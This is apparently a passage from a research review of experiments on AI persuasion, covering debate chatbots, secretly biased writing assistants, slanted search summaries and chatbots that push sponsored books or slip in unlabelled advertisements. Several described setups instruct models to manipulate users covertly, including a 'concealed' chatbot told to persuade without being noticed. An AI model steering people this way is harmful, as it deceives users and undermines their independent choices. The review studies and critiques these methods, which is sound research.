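The figures in the second-to-last column don't show that a campaign video (13.5) is more persuasive than a champion debater (8.3), because they measure different things. The video figure counts people who moved into support, while the debater figure is the average change in everyone's ratings. Someone who goes from 45 to 55 on a 0–100 scale may count fully on the first measure but as only a 10-point change on the second. The issues, countries and control conditions also differ.

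Comparisons within a row are much safer, but they don't account for how long each one took. The video lasted a minute at most. The chats in Chen and colleagues' experiment had a median of seven turns, and conversations of about that length took nine minutes in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. So the immigration video had two-thirds of the AI's effect in perhaps a tenth of the time, and the static text did about as well relative to a conversation.

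The chatbot is the better choice for a campaign that has a voter's full attention for ten minutes, but the ranking could be different if the user gives it only thirty seconds. Chen and colleagues didn't test a one-minute chat, and we can't estimate its effect by dividing the AI's effect by nine, because the first minute may well have more effect than the ninth.

### More information, faster

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it can write and how quickly. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

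To test whether reply length and speed mattered, the researchers built a slower AI that matched the debaters on both, replying with about 55 words after about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Conversations with the slower AI lasted as many turns as those with the normal AI, so the lead didn't disappear because people gave up sooner.

The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. Participants seemed unable to tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

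The slowdown is good evidence that throughput matters, because the researchers assigned it at random. There is weaker evidence that throughput matters because it lets persuaders make more claims. Persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways, and Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from telling models to use facts. The instruction helped Claude and Grok but made OpenAI's models considerably less persuasive. Conversations with more sources and numbers were also not associated with more attitude change.

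When Lin and colleagues forbade the AI to use facts, the pro-Poilievre model lost most of its effect on vote choice in Canada, but the ban made no clear difference for Carney or for either Polish candidate. Chen and colleagues add that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation generally, and so less persuasive for reasons unrelated to facts.

Length is one possible explanation for the disagreement. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' first experiment wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, while the AI in the contest with the debaters wrote around 1,900 (294 words per reply over about 6.5 turns). An instruction to use more facts might have less effect when the model has less room for them.

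The researchers varied how much the AI wrote but not how much people read, so it is untested whether the AI would keep its lead with a user who is barely reading. A user who reads only the first 50 words of each reply would see about the same amount of text from the normal AI as from the slow one, and would miss the other 244 words of the normal AI's reply.

Whether more claims still persuade better when people skim depends on why they persuade, which the researchers say they can't tell from their data. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a given person finds convincing. In either case, the advantage should shrink when people skim. But it might survive if people take the number of claims as a cue that the case is strong, as the elaboration likelihood model allows.

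The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. This is important for the driver because a voice assistant can answer her at once, as the normal AI did, but can't usefully speak 294 words at a time while she is changing lanes.

The researchers suggest that the AI's long, rapid replies may have left participants with less time to think of objections. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans', because attitudes that people form with less thought tend to fade sooner. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later and found no sign of this. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. But the test isn't very sensitive, because so little of either effect remained.

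### Attitudes and actions

Almost all the results so far concern what people say, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments in which the AI tried to get participants to sign a real petition. The experiments had 14,779 participants in total, and signing meant giving a name and email address to the organisation behind the petition. The AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

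The second experiment compared eight strategies, and the ones that changed attitudes most differed from the ones that changed behaviour most. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for the petition, but it was the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points.

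Participants' reports suggest why. In conditions where they said they had learned more, their attitudes moved further (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but signing did not increase (−0.15). Learning about child poverty may make people care more about it without making them more likely to sign.

The researchers' claim that effects on attitudes and behaviour are uncorrelated is less certain than it sounds. The correlation across the eight strategies was 0.18, but with only eight data points the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. With 15 conditions in the first experiment, the range is roughly −0.5 to 0.55. The experiments failed to find a strong relationship, but they don't rule one out. The evidence that the information strategy performed poorly is more convincing because it comes from a direct comparison of large random groups.

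Attitudes also moved mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. The US election experiment had a similar pattern. Talking to the pro-Trump model made Trump supporters rate themselves 2.6 points more likely to vote but had no detectable effect on how likely Harris supporters were to vote.

A survey of attitudes could therefore miss an important effect of incidental persuasion. If a shopper already dislikes factory farming, an assistant that mentions a petition while helping her choose eggs can hardly change her opinion, but it might get her to sign. To detect that effect, researchers would have to offer shoppers a petition and count how many in each group sign it.

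These are still easy actions. The petition opened in a window inside the study, minutes after the conversation, and participants in the experiment comparing the AI with canvassers could donate at most £1. When the researchers offered those participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### How the experiments hold attention

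Researchers secure participants' attention partly by paying them. The UK experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Both the contest with human experts and the petition experiments paid about £12 an hour. Participants must open the conversation and type something to earn the fee.

Participants in these experiments don't choose the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues picked the first ten issues partly because public support for them was moderate, which left room for opinions to move in both directions. People who raise a political topic with a chatbot themselves may well pick one they have firmer views on.

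The software also required at least two turns in the UK experiments. In the contest with human experts, the two sides had to take turns, neither could paste in text, and the conversation ended if either side did nothing for four minutes. A user who is cooking dinner could easily leave a reply unread for that long, which would have ended the conversation.

Finally, researchers exclude some of the people who aren't paying attention. The contest with human experts excluded anyone who failed an engagement test marked by GPT-4. The first petition experiment randomised 8,412 people and dropped 73 of them for failing an attention check. Such small numbers barely affect these results, and the checks reduce the noise from careless answers. But in a study of distracted users, the same rule would exclude the people the study is meant to measure.

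Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues could have stopped after two turns and kept their fee, but they continued for seven on average. This suggests that people will often continue a political conversation with an AI once they have started one. We can't infer from it how many would start one without being paid, and the researchers call this a critical bottleneck. Turns and minutes are also poor measures of reading, because a person can spend nine minutes in a chat and skim every reply.

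The designs therefore don't measure how much exposure people would get from an AI they were using for something else, or how much of it they would take in. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites work suggesting that digital messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how well they persuade each person. If that also holds for AI assistants, the standard design holds reach constant and measures persuasiveness, which varies less. An assistant with a tenth of the effect per conversation could still change more minds than the AI that beat the debaters if more than ten times as many people used it.

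## Experiments in which the AI helps users write or look things up

To study people in the teacher's position, researchers secretly bias an AI that helps participants with a real task, such as writing a post or learning about an unfamiliar law. Afterwards they ask participants for their own views, preferably in a survey that seems to have little to do with the AI.

### The first co-writing experiment

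Earlier experiments had suggested that a biased writing assistant can skew reviews of films and restaurants. Jakesch and colleagues tested whether one could also change writers' opinions on a public issue. On a mock Reddit page, 1,506 Americans replied to a post asking whether social media is good for society.

About a third of the participants wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that ran on GPT-3. About a second and a half after they stopped typing, it began to spell out a continuation in grey letters. They could accept the continuation word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or ignore it.

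The researchers used two hidden instructions to slant the assistant's suggestions. The first came before the writer's text and told GPT-3 to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. GPT-3 still tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges later rated 86% of the full-sentence suggestions as supporting the intended side, but only 62% of those that completed a sentence the writer had begun. Without a check like this, researchers who found no effect couldn't tell whether the slanted suggestions had failed to persuade users or users had never seen them.

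The slant had a large effect on the posts. Compared with unaided writers, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue in any given sentence that social media is good for society, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The standardised effect on the opinion expressed in the post was about 0.5 in each direction.

The writers' own attitudes moved less than half as far. In the survey afterwards, 45% of writers with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of the unaided writers, a standardised effect of 0.22. The critical assistant had an effect of 0.19 in the other direction. Some writers probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, since the slant was strongest in the posts of people who took less than 160 seconds. A researcher who looked only at the text would therefore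 overestimate how much the writers' attitudes had changed.

The control group had no assistant, rather than a neutral one. Using any clever assistant might make people warmer towards technology, including social media, which would add to the favourable assistant's effect and subtract from the critical one's. Since the two effects were nearly equal in size, this shared part is only about (0.22 − 0.19) / 2, or 0.015, while the part due to the slant is (0.22 + 0.19) / 2, or about 0.2. Testing opposite slants can therefore partly replace a neutral control.

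The researchers asked participants only at the end what they had thought beforehand, so that they wouldn't commit to a view early. The assistant had shifted these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations, so some people seem to have remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one. Asking people afterwards what they used to think is therefore a poor substitute for asking them in advance.

### Five more topics and a better baseline

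Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) developed the method further in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

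In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group had no assistant but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The final survey mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to make the purpose harder to guess.

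In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The researchers had surveyed participants' views weeks earlier, which gave them a baseline. The gap also made people less likely to remember their answers or connect the survey with the essay.

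People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a scale from 1 to 5, Science News reports. In the second experiment, their views had shifted from those they held weeks before, while the control group's had not. If the answers had a standard deviation of 1.25, which is plausible for a five-point question, half a point would be a standardised effect of 0.4, about twice what Jakesch and colleagues found. The studies used different topics and models, so the gap wouldn't show that assistants had become more persuasive.

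About three-quarters of the people with the biased assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. Jakesch and colleagues had asked the same question about balance. Only 10% of the writers who probably agreed with their assistant noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of those who probably didn't.

The question is a flawed measure of detection, though, because someone who finds the suggestions reasonable but one-sided can't say so in a single answer. It also doesn't cover which way the suggestions leaned. Researchers could ask people which side the assistant favoured and compare their answers with those of people who had a neutral assistant. This would show how many had detected the slant and how many were guessing.

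### Co-writing compared with reading

People who read a list of arguments changed their views less than people who saw the AI's arguments as suggestions while writing, so co-writing seems to have an effect beyond that of reading. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people building the AI's views into their own writing.

That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The people who read the list also wrote an essay and were free to use what they had read. The groups also differed in other ways. The list came before anyone started writing, while the suggestions appeared as people wrote and continued their sentences. People can also skim a list, but a suggestion appears where they are looking.

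A stricter test would pair participants. One would write with the assistant, and the other would see the same suggestions at the same points in the task, in a side panel, but couldn't insert them. This would hold the arguments and their timing constant, though the suggestions would fit the second person's sentences less well.

### Warnings and debriefing

In the second experiment, some participants received a warning about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others learned about it right after writing. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes.

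Accounts of the wording differ. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says they told people the AI would be biased, or had been. Science News compares the message to the standard disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The difference matters because a disclaimer about mistakes gives no hint that the suggestions lean one way.

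The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from the warning or debriefing. Suppose the 1,097 participants were split evenly among four groups: no assistant, an assistant without a message, an assistant with a warning, and an assistant with a debriefing. With an SD of 1.25, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 0.2 points. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers would narrow that margin, but the experiment could still miss a warning that reduced a half-point effect by a quarter, or 0.125 points.

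Warnings have worked in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that stressing the risk of error made people less likely to follow wrong advice in a medical task. In the experiment on economic questions, a warning about political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive in a focused conversation. A person arguing with a chatbot can respond to such a warning by doubting the chatbot's claims, but a writer who accepts only the suggestions she agrees with has less to doubt. Knowing that the assistant is biased also doesn't give her the arguments it left out.

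Researchers who secretly bias an assistant rely on debriefing to undo its effects, but these participants kept their shifted attitudes after learning the truth. Jakesch and colleagues later paid their participants to read an explanation of the experiment that linked to a nonpartisan overview of both sides, and 1,469 did. This seems more promising because it offers the arguments the assistant left out, but the researchers only asked for comments on the study and did not measure attitudes again.

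### Looking up an unfamiliar topic

People who look something up often know little about it, so a slanted answer may form their opinion rather than change it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to learn about two obscure topics from a chatbot. Conservatives usually support one of the topics, such as covenant marriage (which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage), and liberals usually support the other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 (a wildlife protection law). A hidden instruction made the chatbot liberal or conservative for some participants, while others used a neutral version.

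Most people treated the chatbot like a search engine: about 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% wanted the chatbot's opinion. The slanted versions still shifted people's opinions, including those of members of the opposing party. On the conservative topics, for example, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot became more supportive than Democrats who used the neutral one.

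On the liberal topics, however, the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal version had no detectable further effect. The researchers had tested the neutral version on a political questionnaire, and it declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions. It may have had a slant that the questionnaire missed, or a plain description of a wildlife law may make people like it. Either way, the liberal chatbot would probably have seemed persuasive if the study had compared its users with people who learned nothing, rather than with users of the neutral chatbot.

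Participants also drafted a city budget and asked the same chatbot for feedback. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. In this task, 48% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion, inviting advice on the decision the researchers measured.

### When the default answer has a slant

A chatbot's answers can lean one way even when nobody has told it to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries drawn from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write as a historian and teacher (the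 default version), or to take a liberal or a conservative perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate.

After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The differences in the table are calculated from the rounded averages.

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference from default GPT-4o |
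|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | −0.10 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | – |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.21 |

The default summaries produced slightly more liberal opinions than Wikipedia did, with a standardised effect of 0.14. This difference is enough to change which of the deliberately slanted versions appears more persuasive. The liberal version has nearly twice the effect of the conservative one when Wikipedia is the control condition, but half the effect when the default version is the control.

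Both comparisons are legitimate. Comparing a slanted chatbot with its default version measures what would happen if a company added the slant to a product people already use. The comparison with Wikipedia measures what happens when people switch from an encyclopaedia to a chatbot. Neither measures the effect of a slanted summary compared with an unslanted one, since Wikipedia may have a slant of its own. A study of a writing assistant has the same problem if its "neutral" condition is the model without special instructions. Researchers could at least have judges rate the control's output for slant, as Jakesch and colleagues did for their biased assistants.

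The evidence for the default slant's effect is fairly weak. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect when liberals, moderates and conservatives were analysed separately. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect in each group. GPT-4o tended to write liberal summaries of a wide range of similar events, so its slant wasn't limited to these two. The participants read what the researchers gave them and didn't ask questions of their own.

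### Why people's views move

The main explanation for the co-writing results is self-persuasion, in which people change their own minds by putting an argument into words. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this could happen in several ways. Writers might notice that their essay doesn't match their opinion and adjust the opinion to remove the conflict, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. As Daryl Bem's self-perception theory proposes, people without a firm view might infer one from what they have just written, as an observer would. Or writing might bring one side's arguments to mind and leave them the easiest to recall when the survey begins, a process called biased scanning.

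These accounts make different predictions. Dissonance should matter most for people who wrote against their own view, and self-perception for people who had no clear view. If biased scanning is responsible, the effect should shrink once people have had time to think of other arguments. Neither of the 2026 experiments was designed to distinguish between these accounts.

About 30% of the people who had the assistant in the first 2026 experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. If self-persuasion required people to put the AI's words into their essays, these people's attitudes should not have shifted. But they could have taken an idea from a suggestion and expressed it in their own words. *Reactive Writers* describes writers doing something close to this. Across the 1,291 writing sessions it analyzed, topics in the suggestions tended to appear in the finished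 essays, even after allowing for the text that writers had accepted directly. This association could partly arise because the model bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed.

Comparing people who accepted many suggestions with people who accepted few doesn't show the effect of accepting them either. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted more suggestions when they probably already agreed with the assistant. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomise acceptance, for instance by disabling the tab key for half the writers.

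New information probably explains some of the effect, since people may learn of an argument they hadn't considered. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because reading the list of arguments had less effect than co-writing. In the 2023 experiment, the posts also favored the assistant's position from the first sentence, and this slant didn't grow as it might have if writers were gradually learning more. This is weaker evidence, because a suggestion can change what a sentence says without changing the writer's mind.

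*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* describes a more direct test. The researchers made a mock page of twelve search results about a health issue such as raw milk. Four results stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. Some of the 2,004 participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of the same results that mentioned only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summary also appeared elsewhere on the page, yet it moved attitudes by about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. Participants may not have read all twelve results, so some of the summary may still have been new to them.

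The summary had more effect at the top of the page (roughly 0.5 points) than in the middle (roughly 0.3). Anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on whatever comes first, may explain the difference, but more people probably read the top of a page than the middle. Anchoring can't account for most of the effect in the middle, where the summary came after several other results.

Something similar to anchoring could happen in writing. *Reactive Writers* reports that people often turned to the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas. Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the initial idea is his. Researchers could test whether this protects people by withholding the suggestions from a randomly chosen group of writers until they have drafted an outline.

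Participants might also have guessed what the researchers wanted and answered accordingly. In the 2023 experiment, only about 14% mentioned that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. About 35% of them would have called social media good for society anyway, so if only this group had changed their answers, the share of all participants giving that answer would have risen by at most about 9 percentage points (65% of 14%). It actually rose by 10. Some people may have guessed without saying so, but guessing is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise.

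Warning participants about the assistant's bias should have made the purpose of the experiment easier to guess, but the shift stayed about the same size. This also suggests that the shift didn't come from participants guessing the purpose. Fisher and colleagues' results are more open to this objection, because participants gave their opinions on a topic immediately before and after a chat about it.

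### Busy, but thinking about the issue

All the co-writing experiments measured attitudes toward the essay's topic. The writers had to argue for a position on that topic, so they were unusually likely to persuade themselves. A teacher writing to parents about a school trip has no such reason to take a position on testing, even if her AI assistant slips in a remark about it.

The results therefore can't show how a slant affects people's views when it concerns something other than the task. Researchers could test this by asking people to write about the school trip, having the assistant make a passing remark about testing, and asking about testing in a later survey. If self-persuasion is the main cause, the effect should be much smaller, because few writers would have reason to develop the remark into an argument.

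The experiments also did not vary how demanding the writing was. People who struggle to finish an essay may be less able to question the AI's suggestions, but they may also ignore the suggestions to avoid losing their train of thought. Randomly assigning people to an easy or a difficult version of the same essay would show which effect is larger.

The researchers also measured attitudes soon after the writing. The 2023 task took 5.9 minutes on average, including the survey, and the 2026 experiments tested only short-term effects. Biased scanning could produce a shift that disappears by the next day. But people use writing assistants repeatedly, and small shifts might add up. Detecting either pattern would take more than one session. The experiments also don't show what a weaker slant would do, because the researchers deliberately made their assistants strongly one-sided. Audits would be needed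 to find out how one-sided commercial assistants are.

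## Experiments in which the AI steers choices, and whether users notice

An AI that helps someone choose a product can steer the choice, and researchers can record what the person chooses without asking for opinions. They can also test whether users noticed the steering, because they know which products the AI was promoting.

### The sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues built an online bookshop to study this. It stocked 5,495 popular Kindle titles at an average price of $7.40, and 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive after the study. The software randomly chose a fifth of the books shown to each person and marked them as sponsored.

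About 400 people used each of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top of each page of results. In the others, a chatbot searched the catalogue and showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The placement-only chatbot listed the sponsored book first but described all five neutrally. The persuasive chatbot had instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book. The labelled chatbot did the same, but a notice warned people that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. The concealed chatbot had instructions to persuade people so subtly that they wouldn't notice.

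| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Placement-only chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
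| Concealed chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

The software picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no better on average than the rest, and someone who ignored the promotion would choose one about 20% of the time. The search page's rate was 22.4%, close enough to 20% that the difference could be chance, so the search page works almost as a control condition without steering.

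The baseline also gives a rough idea of how many people each chatbot swayed. If 20 in 100 would have picked a sponsored book anyway, the persuasive chatbot changed the choices of about 41 of the other 80, or roughly half, and the concealed chatbot changed the choices of about 21, or roughly a quarter.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models from different companies, assigned at random, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers found no significant differences between the models, so the result doesn't depend on one company's model. But it may depend on the persuasive chatbot's instructions, which said that participants had consented to being deceived. This may have made the models more likely to push participants.

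The chatbots praised the sponsored books and played down the others. The persuasive chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and it often added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly in a line or two. Conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions were more likely to end with a sponsored choice. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so something else about the conversations may have led to both the tactics and the choice. If the tactics do work, users would find them hard to notice, because they can't easily tell when a dull description belongs to a book they would have loved.

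### Low stakes

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and only about a third kept it. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the money. Most participants therefore cared little about the decision the chatbot was steering.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasive chatbot created genuine conviction, because people who used it kept their books at least as often as people who used the search page. The evidence for this is weak. Chatbot users kept their books at a rate 4.6 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval runs from −4.7 to 13.8. Keeping a book also shows only that someone values it at more than a dollar.

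A stricter measure would be the share of all participants who chose a sponsored book and kept it. If people kept sponsored and other books equally often, that share would be about 23% with the persuasive chatbot (0.612 × 0.376) and 7% with the search page (0.224 × 0.331). The gap would be 16 percentage points, compared with 39 when counting everyone who chose a sponsored book.

The effect could well be smaller for a laptop or a pension, because people would check the chatbot's claims. These participants had little reason to check, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. But a real advertiser would match products to users' tastes instead of choosing them at random, which might make persuasion easier.

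The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share who kept their book fell by 5.2 percentage points with the persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 with the search page. Only 37.6% had kept their book before being told, so the 5.2-point fall equals about one in seven of them. Salvi and colleagues call the fall modest, which it is as a share of all participants.

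### How the detection score works

The exit survey asked participants whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes saw a list of all the books from their session and marked the ones the chatbot had seemed to favour. A participant's detection score is the share of the marked books that were really sponsored, or zero if she had noticed no bias. The average score in a group is therefore roughly

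Detection score = share who noticed bias × average accuracy of those who noticed

For the persuasive chatbot, this is 0.223 × 0.801, or about 17.9%. For some other versions, multiplying the two numbers gives a slightly different result from the published score, because the researchers averaged across the five models.

The score of 17.9% was low mainly because most people didn't notice any bias. Only 22.3% did, and they were right four times out of five. Even if all of them had still chosen a sponsored book, about 64% of the people who chose one would have reported no bias ((61.2 − 22.3) / 61.2).

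Some of those who reported bias were probably guessing. If guessers mark books at random, a fifth of their picks will be right by chance, and the share of people who really knew is

(detection score − 0.2 × share who noticed) / 0.8

This gives about 17% for the persuasive chatbot, 8% for the concealed one and less than 1% for the search page. Nearly everyone who complained of bias on the search page seems to have been guessing.

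The score also measures only the share of a person's picks that were right, so someone who saw four sponsored books and marked just one of them scores 100%. It depends too on how people understand the word "bias". With the labelled chatbot, only 39.9% said they had noticed any, although the researchers had told everyone that it would promote some books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot. Some may instead have thought that promotion isn't bias if the shop admits to it. Asking separately whether people had seen any labels would help to distinguish these explanations.

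### Advertisements in everyday tasks

The bookshop chatbot steered the decision people had come to make, whereas Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied promotion that was often irrelevant to the task. They told 179 Americans that the study was about a chatbot's personality. Participants used the chatbot for three assigned tasks, such as writing a story, making a meal plan or drafting a cover letter, followed by a task of their own and a few minutes of free use.

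Some participants used an ordinary chatbot. For the others, the software identified the topic of the conversation, chose one of ten relevant products at random, and prompted the chatbot to work it into its answers. Products came up about eight times per conversation on average. Half of the people shown these advertisements also saw a small "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of each answer that contained one.

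Between 67% and 88% of the people who received advertisements, depending on the group, noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant noticed that the chatbot had put Marvel in a story but thought the reference was relevant, not an attempt to make anyone like Marvel. When the researchers asked directly, about half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only a handful had clicked it. More people tried to control the advertisements by asking the chatbot to stop.

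Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with none. When the advertisements came with the link, participants rated the chatbot as less trustworthy and more intrusive. Each of the six groups (three kinds of chatbot on two models) had only about 30 people, so these comparisons are rough. The researchers also set the chatbot to advertise whenever a product was remotely relevant, which probably made the advertisements easier to spot than occasional ones.

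The study measured what people thought of the chatbot, not whether the advertisements worked. Twenty-seven of the roughly 120 people who received advertisements asked the chatbot about a promoted product, which shows interest but not persuasion. Because the product was chosen at random, researchers could measure persuasion by asking everyone to rate all ten products for their topic, then comparing ratings of the one the chatbot had mentioned with ratings of the other nine. Participants wouldn't need to know which product the question was about.

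### Decisions can change when ratings don't

Companies often judge an assistant by asking whether users trust it and like its answers. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) shows why these questions could miss persuasion. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. They chose stocks that looked about equally good and gave the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own ranking.

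For half of the participants, the AI framed its arguments around their values and circumstances. The researchers kept the evidence and the recommended ranking the same. This personalisation raised the share of participants who changed their ranking, from 35.0% to 59.2%. Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

Neither form detectably changed how people rated the AI on seven measures, including trust, intelligence and answer quality. With 120 people on each side of the comparison, the margin of error is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the experiment could have missed a small change in ratings. But a company that monitored only those ratings would probably have missed a 24-point difference in decisions.

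People reported feeling more influenced when the AI tailored its arguments to them, so self-reports can pick up persuasion if the question is about influence rather than trust. But noticing the influence doesn't seem to have been enough to stop it.

Personalisation made little difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments. One possible reason for the contrast is that a person's age or risk tolerance directly affects which stock suits her, but has much less to do with whether a public policy is a good idea.

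Ratings can also fall while persuasion stays the same. Noels and colleagues describe a study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the arguments were labeled as AI-written. In another study they describe, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent but were no less likely to use the advice. To learn whether a label protects people, researchers need to measure what people believe or do after seeing it.

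### Why people miss the influence

A shopper can't reliably report whether a chatbot changed her choice, because she has no way to know which book she would otherwise have chosen. The experiment can estimate the chatbot's effect only for a group, by comparing that group's choices with those of people who used a different version of the shop.

A shopper is more likely to notice what the chatbot said than what it left out. And if she likes the book, her reasons for choosing it will seem like her own, even if they came from the chatbot. In all five versions of the shop, participants were about equally confident that their book suited them.

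Self-reports also overestimate detection if a survey counts every "yes", because some people remember seeing things they weren't shown. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 29.5% of people who had seen no label saying they were talking to an AI remembered seeing one. As with writing assistants, asking the same question of a control group that was not steered would correct for this, but the bookshop experiments had no such group, since even the search page gave sponsored books the best positions.

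### Asking about awareness

Questions about bias belong at the end of a study, and participants shouldn't be able to go back and change their earlier answers.

The questions can then become more specific. For the teacher who writes with a slanted assistant, researchers might begin with "What did you think of the suggestions?" and then ask what she thinks the study was about. If she mentions a slant at this point, the questions haven't suggested it to her. Next, they could ask whether the assistant seemed to favour one side and, whatever she answers, have her choose which side it favoured. A forced choice is useful because some people have a vague impression that they wouldn't call bias. If people picked up anything, more than half of the answers across a large group will be right. When the study is about product choices, the list of options should include some products that the assistant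 never mentioned.

Tang and colleagues followed a similar order, first raising advertising after participants had rated the chatbot and answered open questions, including one about products and brands. Salvi and colleagues asked about bias near the end of their survey, but they had recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. Those people may have been more suspicious than ordinary shoppers, which would make the detection scores too high.

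Researchers can also look for signs that users noticed the steering in conversation logs, where no survey question has influenced what users say. For instance, they can count how often users ask why the assistant keeps mentioning a brand. These questions show that some users noticed something, but users who don't ask may have noticed too, because many people will notice an advertisement and carry on with their task.

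If the study includes a follow-up, researchers can also test whether asking participants about bias affects their attitudes. They can ask a randomly chosen half in the first session and the other half only at the end of the study. If the first half's attitudes have moved back further toward where they started by the follow-up, the questions probably acted as a warning.

### Notices that say an AI is involved

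*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest kind of disclosure, a label saying who wrote the message. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Participants were told that an AI had written it, that a human had written it, or nothing about its author.

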